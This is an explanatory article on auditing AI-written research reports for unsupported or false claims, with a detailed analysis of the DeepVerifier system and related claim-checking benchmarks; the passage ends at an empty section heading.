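# Checking unsupported claims in AI-written research reports with follow-up questions

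## What is being checked, and why by questions

A research report is a long, cited text that a language model writes after finding and reading sources on its own. Products that write such reports are usually called deep research agents. Google released one, Gemini Deep Research, in late 2024. OpenAI followed in February 2025, and Perplexity, xAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies now offer their own.

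AI-written research reports read smoothly and carry many links, so their errors are easy to miss. One way to look for errors is to have a checker, which may be the same model that wrote the report, pick out claims that look risky in the unchecked draft. A claim is any statement that evidence could show to be true or false. The checker turns each risky claim into a narrow follow-up question, answers it from outside sources, and compares the answer with the draft.

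### How a claim loses its support

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written stock-market research, describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, searching, reading, extracting, synthesising and verifying. An agent asked about a company's prospects splits the job into parts, such as past accounts, forecasts and key risks, and runs searches for each part. It takes notes on what it finds and writes the report from those notes.

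In many systems, a separate model handles each job. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the condensed text into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A fact may be rewritten three times, and its citation has to stay correct through every rewrite. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone. For the three top-ranked open-source systems on a public leaderboard, they compared sampled sentences from each stage with the material that stage had received.

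Summaries of a single page were mostly sound. In the MS-Agent system, only 0.9% contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, summaries that merged all the pages from one search had mistakes in 62% of their sentences, and the researcher's notes had mistakes in 71%. Mistakes here include missing citations as well as invented content.

Many bad sentences never reach the reader, so Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in finished reports back to their origin. In AI-Q, 85% of these errors arose at the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. It dropped them, passed on only some of them, or relied on notes that had none, so content that was in the notes could no longer be traced to a source. In the third system, TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the final errors were invented content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that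 does not contain it. A model made these judgments, and its labels matched human ones on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the percentages are rough.

### Support and truth

By the time the report is finished, a claim may have one or more of three faults:

- The cited page does not contain it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompareDR*, found a report on removing alcohol from wine that described a spinning cone column, gave its operating temperatures, and cited a study of a different technology.
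- The report cites no source for it, so a reader cannot tell whether the model read it somewhere or made it up.
- It is false. One report that Haque and colleagues examined had the UK competition authority closing its investigation of Amazon in February 2024. The government page that the report cited gives 3 November.

Whether a claim is true and whether its citation supports it are separate questions. Another report put Amazon's shares outstanding at about 10.6 billion. Other sources confirm the figure, but the citation does not support it because the cited page never mentions the number of shares. A citation can also support a false claim. Suppose a report states that astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and cites a travel site that contains the same error. Anyone who checks only the citation will accept the claim.

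An unsupported claim may still be true, but the available evidence does not establish it. A contradicted claim is one that reliable evidence shows to be false. The two are easy to confuse when a cited page will not open. Haque and colleagues found a correct claim, that Synopsys was buying Ansys for about $35 billion, attached to a press-release link that led nowhere and had no copy in the Internet Archive. The model had apparently invented the address. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats such invented sources as a separate failure from real sources that do not back the claim. Neither failure shows that the claim is wrong. Yet Wu and colleagues audited their own automated judge and found cases where it had lowered a score because a source was inaccessible. A checker therefore needs a third verdict, "not settled", besides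 "supported" and "contradicted".

A source can also support a claim and still be unreliable. Haque and colleagues sorted cited websites into high-trust ones, such as the US securities regulator and Reuters, and low-trust ones, such as the social network X. In one set of reports, low-trust sites made up 12% of OpenAI's citations and 45% of those from xAI's Grok. A site's reputation is only a rough guide to whether a given page is right, but most audits do not check even that. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark checks every step from the claim to its citation, the source passage and the source's reliability.

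### How many claims lack support

Published error rates mostly measure whether sources support an answer's statements, and they depend heavily on what the auditors counted. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public AI search engines and research agents, with results as of 27 August 2025. They split each answer into statements, set aside filler, and had a model judge whether each listed source supported each remaining statement. They counted a statement as unsupported if no listed source supported it. The share of unsupported statements was 23% to 47% for the search engines, which write short answers from search results. For the research agents, it ranged from 12.5% for GPT-5's to 97.5% for Perplexity's, with Gemini's at 54%.

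The count is lenient because any source in the list can support a statement, even if the sentence cites a different one. It is probably also harsh on some statements, because about 15% of the links failed to yield a readable page, and a statement resting only on such a page would seem to count as unsupported. The model judge's decisions correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62). Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also say they did not test whether the answers were right.

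The 97.5% figure is questionable. The same table rates 58% of Perplexity's citations as accurate, meaning that the cited page supports the statement. Both figures can be correct only if nearly all the accurate citations are for statements classed as filler. Haque and colleagues also reproduce a comparison in which DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 test that also scores citations, rated 90% of the Perplexity agent's citations accurate.

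Haque and colleagues had four agents from 2025 write reports on 25 large US companies. They extracted roughly 20 to 30 claims per report and tested each against its own citation, which is stricter than looking for a match anywhere in the source list. In their discussion, they say that 10 to 20% of claims cannot be verified from their citations, but their tables include higher figures. When the reports followed one research firm's format, the share was 14% for OpenAI, 24% for Perplexity, 30% for Gemini and 47% for Grok. With a second firm's format, it ranged from 17% to 59%.

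Those totals combine claims missing from the cited page with claims whose link was too generic, changeable or inaccessible to use. The proportions vary a lot. For Gemini in the second format, claims missing from the page came to 12% and unusable links to 43%, so most of its failures don't show whether the model misread a source. Professional analysts' reports are also an imperfect baseline, because they often lack citations, and a model searching the web could not verify 19% of the claims in one firm's reports.

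Newer models still have this problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in their own research set-up. For the eleven commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of citations led to a page on the right topic, but the cited page supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. Claims that the page left uncertain counted as failures. As the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

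By November 2026, products still differed widely. Wu and colleagues scored reports out of 100 for the quality of their sources and how well those sources supported the claims. ChatGPT Deep Research with GPT-6 scored 86, Claude Research with Opus 5 scored 70, and Gemini Deep Research with Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 46. These quality ratings cannot be converted into a share of bad claims.

### Why narrow questions

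The usual argument for having a model check a report, even one it wrote itself, is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. Jason Wei calls this the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025). A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Wei's example closest to research is BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. Finding an answer may mean browsing hundreds of websites, but someone with a candidate answer can search directly to check whether it fits the clues.

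A whole report is hard to check. Wei points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. The average GPT-5 research report in the *DeepTRACE* audit had about 142 statements and 18 sources, so checking each statement against each source would take some 2,600 comparisons.

Narrow questions are a way to restore the asymmetry. A checker would have to research Amazon again to redo the report on it, but needs only one page to answer "On what date did the UK competition authority close its investigation of Amazon's marketplace?" Wei also observes that work done in advance can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a maths problem or test cases do for a program. A good follow-up question works a bit like a test case, because it fixes beforehand which answer would refute the claim.

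Some indirect evidence suggests that narrower tasks help. The single-page summaries that did so well in the study by Hirsch and colleagues came from GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in that system. Stronger models with more material to combine made far more mistakes. The decline that Onweller and colleagues saw with more searching is consistent with this. But these results concern writing rather than checking, and the stages differed in more than the breadth of the task.

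Checking an answer is not always easier than finding one. Puzzles exaggerate the difference because they are designed to be easy to check. No single page can settle a broad judgement such as "the company is well placed for growth". Questions about revenue or market share can test the facts behind it, but somebody still has to weigh those facts. Wu and colleagues had a model compare pairs of reports on five qualities, then compared its choices with human ones. Agreement was lowest on evidence, at 59% of 80 pairs. Looking up individual claims changed some individual scores, but the model and humans agreed on which report was better overall in 69 of 80 pairs with or without the lookups.

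The other obstacle is a missing source, which may be behind a paywall or unpublished. Negative claims are hard to confirm for a related reason. A single trial in children would refute "no trial has tested this drug in children", but confirming it would require searching every trial of the drug. Some claims are also easy to make but inherently slow to test. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, whose benefits for the general population would take years to establish.

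### The steps, and how to score them

The check has five steps:

1. Choose the claims that are most likely to be wrong or would do most harm if they were.
2. Write one or more narrow questions about each, so that the answer would confirm or refute the claim.
3. Find answers in outside sources, usually through web search.
4. Decide on a verdict for each claim: supported, contradicted or not settled.
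5. Correct the draft, by changing the claim, qualifying it, replacing its citation or removing it.

Methods that check a model's text with questions or claim by claim include QAGS (2020), RARR (2022), FActScore and Chain-of-Verification (both 2023), and DeepVerifier (2026).

Recall, precision and false alarms describe how well such a check performs. For example, a draft has ten claims, four of them false, and the checker flags three of the false claims and two correct ones. Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here three out of four, or 75%. (Citation studies use "citation recall" differently, for the share of a report's claims that its citations support.) Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, here three out of five, or 60%. The two correct claims that the checker flagged are false alarms. A checker that flagged all ten claims would have 100%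 recall, but only 40% precision and six false alarms.

Recall and precision depend on what counts as an error. Suppose one of the two false alarms is like the Amazon share count, which is true but absent from the cited page. If an error is any claim that its citation doesn't support, and the four false claims are also unsupported, then the draft has five errors and the checker caught four. Recall and precision both become 80%, though the checker flagged the same claims. How strictly numbers are judged also matters. Haque and colleagues used a model that marked about 5% of the claims in one firm's professional reports as errors. When they looked into some of these, the cause was generally rounding or conflicting sources.

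## One complete check, from draft to verdict

DeepVerifier runs the whole check automatically, from spotting weak points in a draft to sending the work back for another try. Wan, Fang and colleagues built it for research agents that answer hard questions by searching the web (*Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, 2026). It checks short answers, such as a name, a date or a number, which is simpler than checking a report. But its prompts are public, and the published results are detailed enough to work out how many errors it caught and how many correct answers it rejected.

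The system starts from the draft answer and the agent's trajectory, a log of everything the agent did to produce it, including its searches, the pages it opened and the code it ran. A decomposition module turns the log into a few follow-up questions. A verification agent looks up the answers on the web, and a judge then scores the draft. In the main experiments, all three components and the agent that wrote the drafts ran on the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

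### From the log to a score

In this made-up example, an agent has to find the year of a researcher's first publication, and its draft answer is 1998.

1. The decomposition module summarises the log. For each step, it lists the sources that the agent visited and the information it took from each, without interpreting them. One entry might be the researcher's homepage, where the oldest paper under "Selected publications" dates from 1998.
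2. The module compares the summary with a list of known failures. It matches each suspicious behaviour to one failure on the list, or reports that it found none. Here it would flag that the agent had relied on an incomplete source.
3. It writes yes-no questions and pairs each with a source that should contain the answer. Its instructions are to propose as few pairs as it can, and never more than three. One pair might be the researcher's entry in a bibliographic database and the question "Does this entry list anything published before 1998?"
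4. The verification agent takes the pairs one at a time, consults the source and returns a brief explanation and an answer. Suppose it finds a conference paper from 1995.
5. The judge reads the task, the draft answer, the summary, the suspected errors and the new answers. It writes a short explanation and gives a score: 1 for entirely incorrect, 2 for mostly incorrect, 3 for mostly correct and 4 for entirely correct. The answer 1998 would presumably get a 1.
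6. A score of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection. The judge then writes a brief reflection and up to three instructions, such as "Open the database entry and sort it by date", and the agent tries the task again. If the evidence already reveals the right answer, the instructions can include it. The cycle ends when a draft scores 3 or 4, or when the agent runs out of retries.

The summary is necessary because the logs that Wan and colleagues collected averaged 33 steps and 8.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than a model can read at once. In the example, the decomposition module has already chosen where to look, so the verification agent only has to search there for an earlier publication.

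The verification agent's prompt contains the source and the question, but not the draft answer or the log. This is separate answering, but a yes-no question often reveals what the draft says, as "before 1998" does here. Models tend to agree with whatever such a question suggests. Wan and colleagues use a yes-no format, but one of their examples of a good question, "What is the exact figure for Y in the latest report X?", does not fit it.

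The four-point scale has no score for "not settled". If the database were offline, the judge would still have to accept or reject 1998. Written scoring guides also grade qualities such as source quality from "poor" to "excellent", but the published judge prompt doesn't include them, so it is unclear how much they affect the score. The prompt for writing the retry instructions describes the rejected draft as wrong and doesn't allow for a mistaken judge, so rejecting a correct answer leads to an instruction to look for a different one.

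### The list of known failures

To build the list, Wan and colleagues ran an agent on 90 tasks from WebAggregatorQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several websites. The agent was Cognitive Kernel-Pro, an open-source system, again running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It got about half of the tasks right. For each failed task, two research staff compared the agent's log with a human solution and noted "error points", specific mistakes such as missing vital evidence, using an invalid source or misreading an instruction. They merged only the duplicates, which left 555 error points, or roughly a dozen per failed task.

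On average, 63% of one annotator's error points also appeared on the other's list, which Wan and colleagues call relatively high agreement. The other annotator missed the remaining 37% or didn't regard them as mistakes, even with a correct solution to compare against. A third annotator would probably have added more error points.

Two annotators with several years of experience in AI research then sorted the error points. They grouped 50 of them to get a first set of labels, and went through several rounds of merging, dropping and redefining labels. The abstract calls the resulting list "automatically constructed", but by this account people did the annotating and the sorting. The list has thirteen subclasses in five classes:

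- Finding sources. This is the most common class, and includes consulting the wrong evidence and relying on generic searches.
- Reasoning, the next most common. The agent jumps to a conclusion, misinterprets what it has read, or makes invented or overconfident claims.
- Understanding the problem and breaking it down, where the agent misunderstands the instructions or drifts away from the goal.
- Action errors, such as failing to operate a web page, getting a format wrong or using the wrong modality (text instead of an image, for instance).
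- Running out of steps, often because an early mistake led to a long, fruitless search.

The first three classes are the most likely to show up in a finished report. A checker that has the report but not the log would still struggle with some of them. It can detect that a cited page is a poor source for a claim, but not that the agent ran only one generic search.

Wan and colleagues chose WebAggregatorQA for the list so they could test DeepVerifier on different data. But their description of the main test refers readers to the table of WebAggregatorQA runs for details of the test answers. Both sets have 90 tasks, so the reference may just be a mistake. If the list did come from the same runs as the test, the results would make the list look better than it is.

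### How many wrong answers it caught

The main test used GAIA-Web, the web-browsing tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Wan and colleagues compared the full system with two cut-down versions. One had no verification agent, so the judge had no outside evidence. The other had no decomposition module, so a web agent had to check the whole answer at once.

The results appear only as percentages, but the counts can be calculated from them. Every accuracy figure on GAIA-Web is a whole number of ninetieths (51.11% is 46 out of 90), so there were 90 answers. The precision and recall figures fit only if 42 of the 90 were wrong. For example, the full system's recall of 71.43% is 30 out of 42, and its precision of 75% is 30 out of 40.

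| Version | Wrong answers caught (of 42) | False alarms (of 48 right answers) | Correct verdicts (of 90) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepVerifier | 30 | 10 | 68 | 75% | 71% | 73.2 |
| Web agent without decomposition | 20 | 3 | 65 | 87% | 48% | 61.5 |
| Judge without retrieval | 6 | 0 | 54 | 100% | 14% | 25.0 |

F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. According to the abstract, DeepVerifier beats simpler judges by "12%–48%" in F1. These are differences in points: DeepVerifier's 73.2 is about 12 points above 61.5 and 48 points above 25.0. They are not percentage increases in correct verdicts. DeepVerifier judged 68 answers correctly, compared with 65 for the web agent without decomposition.

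The judge without retrieval gave 54 correct verdicts, only six more than the 48 it would have got by accepting every answer. Wan and colleagues found that it noticed obvious problems, such as a program that had failed to run, but missed invented facts and overconfident claims that sounded plausible. A model that reads its own log without outside evidence has little to check such claims against.

Decomposition has a more mixed effect. It caught ten more errors but also rejected seven more right answers, so only ten of its 17 additional flags were real errors. That may be worthwhile for someone who will check every flag by hand, but it is less so if each flag triggers an automatic rewrite. The balance also changes when errors are rarer than they were here. The gain in recall is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of three correct verdicts in 90 could easily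 be.

Wan and colleagues explain the gain by noting that, without decomposition, the web agent tended to solve the whole task again and so made the same mistakes as the agent it was checking. This fits the argument for narrow questions. But the decomposition module summarises the log, compares it with the failure list and writes the questions, and the experiment removed all three steps together. The improvement could come mainly from the questions, from using the list to find the right weak spots, or just from having a readable summary.

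### What the retries added

Wan and colleagues then let the agent retry for up to ten rounds of feedback. They tested this on all 165 questions in GAIA's development set, on BrowseComp, and on XBench-DeepSearch, a Chinese-language search test. The figures are the percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Questions | Model | First draft | Best round | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
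| GAIA, all | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2 | 60.1 | 58.9 |
| GAIA, web browsing | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.1 | 63.3 | 62.2 |
| GAIA, files, reasoning and other | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.6 | 56.2 | 54.9 |
| GAIA, all | GPT-4.1 | 29.5 | 32.5 | 31.9 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| BrowseComp | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5 | 10 | 9 |

On GAIA, Claude's best result came around the fourth round. On XBench-DeepSearch it came in the second. The score then dropped straight back to 41 in the third round, and stayed between 42 and 45 after that. Nobody can tell which round was best without an answer key, so the last column is a fairer guide to what a user would get. By that measure the gains with Claude were about 7 points on GAIA, 3 on XBench-DeepSearch and 4 on BrowseComp. (The abstract credits DeepVerifier with gains of 8% to 11% on parts of GAIA and on XBench. No figure for XBench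 in the tables is higher than 6.)

The counts from the main test help explain why accuracy peaks. If DeepVerifier makes the same decisions in the first round of retries, it accepts 50 of the 90 drafts and sends 40 back. The 50 include 12 wrong answers, which are never retried because the cycle ends once the judge accepts a draft. The 40 include ten right answers, which the agent has to find again while following instructions meant for fixing wrong ones. Retrying raises accuracy only if the agent corrects more of the 30 wrong answers than it loses of the ten right ones.

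More rounds helped at first. On GAIA-Web, the number of right answers rose from 46 to 53 after two rounds and 57 after four, then stayed between 55 and 57. (The main test implies 48 right answers at the start, so the two experiments probably used different runs.) Wan and colleagues found that changes from wrong to right were more common at first but soon tailed off, while changes from right to wrong were less common but continued throughout. By the later rounds, the remaining questions are presumably those the agent cannot solve, along with some whose right answers the judge keeps rejecting.

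GPT-4.1 gained about 2 points after ten rounds, much less than Claude, even though it had more wrong answers to fix. It may have been worse at writing useful feedback or at following it.

It is also hard to say how much of the improvement comes from DeepVerifier's questions, because the retry results include no comparison with an agent that retries without feedback or with advice from a simpler judge. An agent that gets several attempts at a hard search will sometimes succeed on a later one whatever the feedback.

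### Training a smaller model to check

Small open models benefited little from retries, so Wan and colleagues used DeepVerifier to produce training data for them. They collected 400 answers to WebAggregatorQA tasks, with logs, and had DeepVerifier check each one using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict, balanced acceptances and rejections, and split the checks into 4,646 prompt-response pairs to form the DeepVerifier-4K dataset.

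They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on these examples together with an existing set for training research agents. The trained model's accuracy on GAIA rose from 26.7% to 32.2% after ten rounds of checking itself. A version trained only on the existing set gained 2.6 points, and the original Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing. GAIA accuracy was measured on 165 questions, so the gains were about nine more right answers with the new examples and about four without them. This difference of around five answers is encouraging but weak evidence. Even after ten rounds, the small model scored well below Claude's first drafts.

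*Marco DeepResearch* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) took this approach further with the same base model. In its training examples, a separate verifier checks the results of sub-tasks as well as the final answer. The examples also include retries that succeeded after a verifier diagnosed what went wrong in a failed attempt. The finished agent acts as its own verifier. With up to 600 tool calls per question, it matched or beat several agents of around 30 billion parameters on hard search benchmarks. Both the checking and new training questions contributed to this result.

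### Tests with newer models

*FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later test of narrow questions, and it used GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Its sub-questions come from the task instead of the agent's log. If a task asks for a 1980s animated film discussed in a 2023 article whose author once won a certain medal, each of these conditions becomes a sub-question. The agent attempts the task up to four times. The same model then looks for evidence on whether each candidate answer meets each condition, and labels each condition "supported", "contradicted" or "not found" for that answer. The method selects the answer with the highest share of supported conditions.

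Average accuracy over four search benchmarks rose from 59.2% to 67.4% for GPT-5-mini and from 71.3% to 76.9% for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of this gain came from having four attempts to choose from, since picking the answer in which the model had expressed the most confidence gave 65.8% and 75.5%. The comparison closest to DeepVerifier's ablation uses a verifier that gives each answer one overall score, based on how many requirements the evidence seems to support. That gave 64.7% and 75.2%, so separate sub-questions added 2.7 and 1.7 points. Zhao and colleagues had also corrected errors that their own method helped find in one of the benchmarks, though they report a separate test on uncorrected questions.

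Human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 individual verdicts from GPT-5-mini and 142 of 148 from Gemini. Yet in a small sample of five wrong answers per model, 43% of the verdicts from GPT-5-mini and 81% of those from Gemini were "supported". Most of these "supported" verdicts were right, because a wrong answer can meet nearly all the conditions and fail on one. Zhao and colleagues made around 12 to 15 checks per answer on average. DeepVerifier is limited to three questions, so it depends much more on picking the right ones, and even correct, reassuring answers prove little if none of the questions covers the mistake.

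The two methods also treat rejected answers differently. In DeepVerifier's cycle, the new attempt replaces the old one, so a false alarm can permanently lose a right answer. Zhao and colleagues keep every candidate and choose the best at the end. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, GPT-5-mini's accuracy kept rising as they allowed more attempts, from 49.5% with one to 70.0% with 16, without the peak seen in DeepVerifier's results.

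This comparison involves different models and questions, so it is only suggestive. But *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* reports a similar pattern for several open models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. Making an agent continue a single line of work for longer improved results at first but eventually made them worse. Using a modest amount of compute on a verifier improved scores by up to 20 points on benchmarks such as BrowseComp. Zhu and colleagues' agent also compares all its candidate answers before choosing one. So for short answers, keeping a rejected draft as a candidate looks safer than discarding it.

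Better models still raise false alarms. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models, including GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to check whether an agent had completed a task. Every model's programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, accepting 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejecting 79% to 96% of the invalid ones. Writing a program is different from answering questions with web sources, and a program can reject a valid solution over a formatting detail. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a newer model would have avoided DeepVerifier's ten false alarms.

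### From short answers to reports

All of DeepVerifier's tests used questions with short answers that a grader could mark right or wrong. Wan and colleagues write that their approach "extends naturally to report generation", but they did not test this. Zhao and colleagues are more cautious about their own method and say long reports may need different ways of checking and scoring.

Several parts of DeepVerifier would have to change to check a full report. Three questions may be enough for one date, but not for a report with well over a hundred claims. Each claim would need its own verdict, since a single score from 1 to 4 is of little use if 130 claims are sound and 12 are not. The questions would probably have to come from the report's text, because users of commercial products may not get the full log. Trying again would mean rewriting the whole document to fix a few sentences.

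Reaching a verdict on individual claims seems feasible. A checker in *DeepFact* (2026) looks for answers to detailed questions in the documents it retrieves. It correctly judged 83.4% of claims from research reports, 14.3 percentage points more than the best earlier system of its kind.

Sending a report back for revision has worked less well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested this on five research agents, including OpenAI's and Perplexity's. In one experiment, the agents received feedback on a single item that the report had failed to cover properly, and they fixed it at least 90% of the time. But 24% to 39% of the items that the first report had covered, depending on the agent, were then missing or less complete, and four of the five agents had worse coverage overall.

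Chen and colleagues also measured the share of cited claims that their sources supported, for the four agents that provide citations. After the feedback, this share fell for all four, by 4 to 27 percentage points depending on the agent and question set. When the researchers only asked Perplexity's agent to reflect on its report and revise it, the share fell by 56 to 67 points. Detailed prompting and a separate agent for revisions did not solve the problem. So a revision meant to fix one unsupported claim could easily create others.

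Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, found a pattern closer to DeepVerifier's. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50 research tasks, scoring the reports against criteria experts had written for each task. Asking the models only to improve their reports changed scores by between −0.5 and +2.4 points out of 100. A round of feedback on gaps in the research, such as topics to explore further or types of source to look for, raised scores by 8 to 15 points. A second round raised DeepSeek's score by another 4 points and GPT-4.1-mini's by 1, but lowered GPT-4.1's by 5.

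This feedback was better informed than a checker's would usually be, because it drew on the experts' criteria. Even so, the first round made the reports fail 16% to 20% of the factual criteria they had previously met. Unlike in DeepVerifier, false alarms are probably not the main cause. The system that Sabharwal and colleagues used rewrites the whole report each time, so sound passages can disappear even when all the feedback is correct. A report checker that works by retrying would face both false alarms and the loss of sound passages.

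*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) proposes a cycle of this kind for long documents, which nobody on the project had built or evaluated as of November 2026. An agent would draft a memo, and a checker would extract the important claims and look for evidence on each. The checker would return any claim it refuted or could not verify to the agent, with the evidence, and then test the revised version. The proposal leaves open when the cycle should stop and how much a single memo may cost before a person should take over. Some claims would never pass, however often the agent revised them, because the available sources don't contain the evidence.

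## Choosing which claims to question

Annotators extracted every claim from two research reports for *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that scores expert-level reports by research agents. They found 728 claims, or about 360 per report. Questioning 360 claims carefully could take well over a thousand searches, so a checker usually has to choose which ones to question, and any errors in the claims it skips stay in the report.

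### Getting the claims out of the text

A single sentence often makes several claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by the ChatGPT of that time, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Extraction therefore splits sentences and rewrites each piece so that it makes sense alone. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "It does not have a king", which nobody can check until "it" is replaced with "Canada".

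DEER's extractor uses the whole report as context but extracts claims from only 20 sentences at a time. Later steps can't recover a claim that extraction misses. With GPT-5-mini, the extractor found 91% of the annotators' claims. With GPT-5.2 and 10 sentences at a time, it found 96% but cost about 17 times as much.

Rewriting can also change a claim. For *VeriFact* (2025), four annotators examined 451 facts that SAFE, a widely used checker, had extracted from model answers. They judged 12.7% of them incomplete, often because the rewriting had dropped necessary context. If "in laboratories" disappears from a claim about solar cells, the checker will question a broader claim than the report makes. Keeping the original sentence next to the extracted claim helps to prevent this. *DeepFact* avoids extraction altogether by treating each sentence as one claim. If any part of the sentence fails,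 the whole sentence fails. (How finely to split claims also affects the accuracy of the verdicts.)

### Which claims a checker can test

*Factcheck-Bench* sorts statements into factual claims, opinions, non-claims such as questions, and remarks such as a chatbot's disclaimers, then checks only the factual claims. The researchers picked 94 answers that were full of facts and prone to error. Of the 678 statements in those answers, 661 were factual claims, so sorting removed only 17. Rating the claims by importance didn't narrow the list much either, because annotators rated only 32 of them less important. A checker that has to choose 20 claims needs to rank them, because asking only whether each claim is important will leave nearly all of them on the list.

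Han and colleagues sort claims by whether they need outside evidence and where the report cites it. The examples here are adapted from theirs.

| Type | Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Has its own citation | Multi-junction solar cells exceed 45% efficiency in laboratories (with a citation) |
| B | Relies on a citation elsewhere in the same section | The gain comes from layering different semiconductors |
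| C | Relies on a citation in an earlier section | Higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need |
| D | Describes or recaps the report | In conclusion, this paper reviewed recent advances |
| E | Needs no citation | Photosynthesis converts light into chemical energy |
| F | Needs a source but has none | These panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane |

DEER checks claims of types A to C against the report's own sources. Only 62.5% of those claims had their own citation, so DEER uses back-tracking for the others. When the model extracts a claim of type B or C, it records the position of the earlier sentence that the claim depends on, and the program copies that sentence's citations to the claim. In the table, the claims about semiconductors and land both get the citation for the 45% figure.

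Han and colleagues tested back-tracking on 131 uncited claims that the model had sorted correctly. Back-tracking recovered about 74% of the right citations, and about 71% of the citations it supplied were right. Collecting every citation in a wide window around the claim recovered 93% of the right citations, but only 56% of the collected citations were right. They estimate that back-tracking raises the share of A–C claims DEER can verify from 62.5% to about 91%. The true figure is probably lower, because the test left out claims that the model had sorted wrongly.

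They also call the method robust to wrong links, since a claim passes only if the inherited source supports it. That protects against passing false claims, but a wrong link can still make a sound claim fail. A correct link may also lead to a page that doesn't cover the claim. For example, if a paper on laboratory efficiency doesn't mention land, the sentence about solar farms is the model's own inference and is worth questioning.

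The biggest gap here is type F claims, which DEER never verifies because the report offers nothing to compare them with. A checker that searches the web can test these claims and should prioritise them, but it first has to recognise them. GPT-5-mini scored 68 out of 100 (F1) at assigning the six types. The instructions also place findings and conclusions in type E at one point and exclude them from it at another. A type F claim that the model mistakes for common knowledge would not be checked.

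### Checking every fact

One policy is to check every claim. Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into facts, starting from a model's first attempt, and looked for each fact in Wikipedia. A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5%. The biographies had 26 to 41 facts each, and annotating one cost $4.

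The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each fact and asks a model whether the fact is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score. But an overall score can be right even if many verdicts are wrong, if the errors cancel out. That is acceptable for ranking models, but correcting a draft requires the individual verdicts to be right.

SAFE, from 2024, searches Google instead. It rewrites each fact to stand alone and discards facts irrelevant to the question. It then runs five searches by default for each remaining fact and compares the fact with the results. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators on 72% of facts and was judged correct in 76 of 100 randomly sampled disagreements.

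Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested both methods on 786 facts from biographies. Their own method, BAFE, checks Wikipedia first, then runs one Google search for whatever Wikipedia does not support.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per text | Minutes per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
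| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore did badly partly because it checks claims only against the subject's own Wikipedia page, while these annotators could use the whole internet. It marked a correct statement about who directed *The Devil's Advocate* as unsupported because the page it used, about an actor in the film, doesn't name the director. SAFE's extra searches returned many duplicates, and Zhao, Liu and colleagues suspect the surplus text sometimes misled the model.

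Both methods remain common baselines, and *OpenFActScore* (2025) provides an open-source version of FActScore. However, SAFE is out of date for research reports, where the checker in *DeepFact* was 27.5 percentage points more accurate. SAFE matches claims to search snippets, but checking a claim in a research report may require reading several full papers.

Wrong verdicts are now a bigger objection to checking every claim than cost. DEER's full evaluation, including its scores for writing and reasoning, costs $0.50 to $1 per report, though it reads only the pages that the report cites. But even at the 84% that SAFE scored on biographies, a report with 360 claims would get more than 50 wrong verdicts, and somebody would have to sort the false alarms from the real errors. FActScore also gives every fact equal weight, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong conclusion. A limited number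 of careful checks may therefore be more useful than hundreds of quick ones.

### Checking a chosen few

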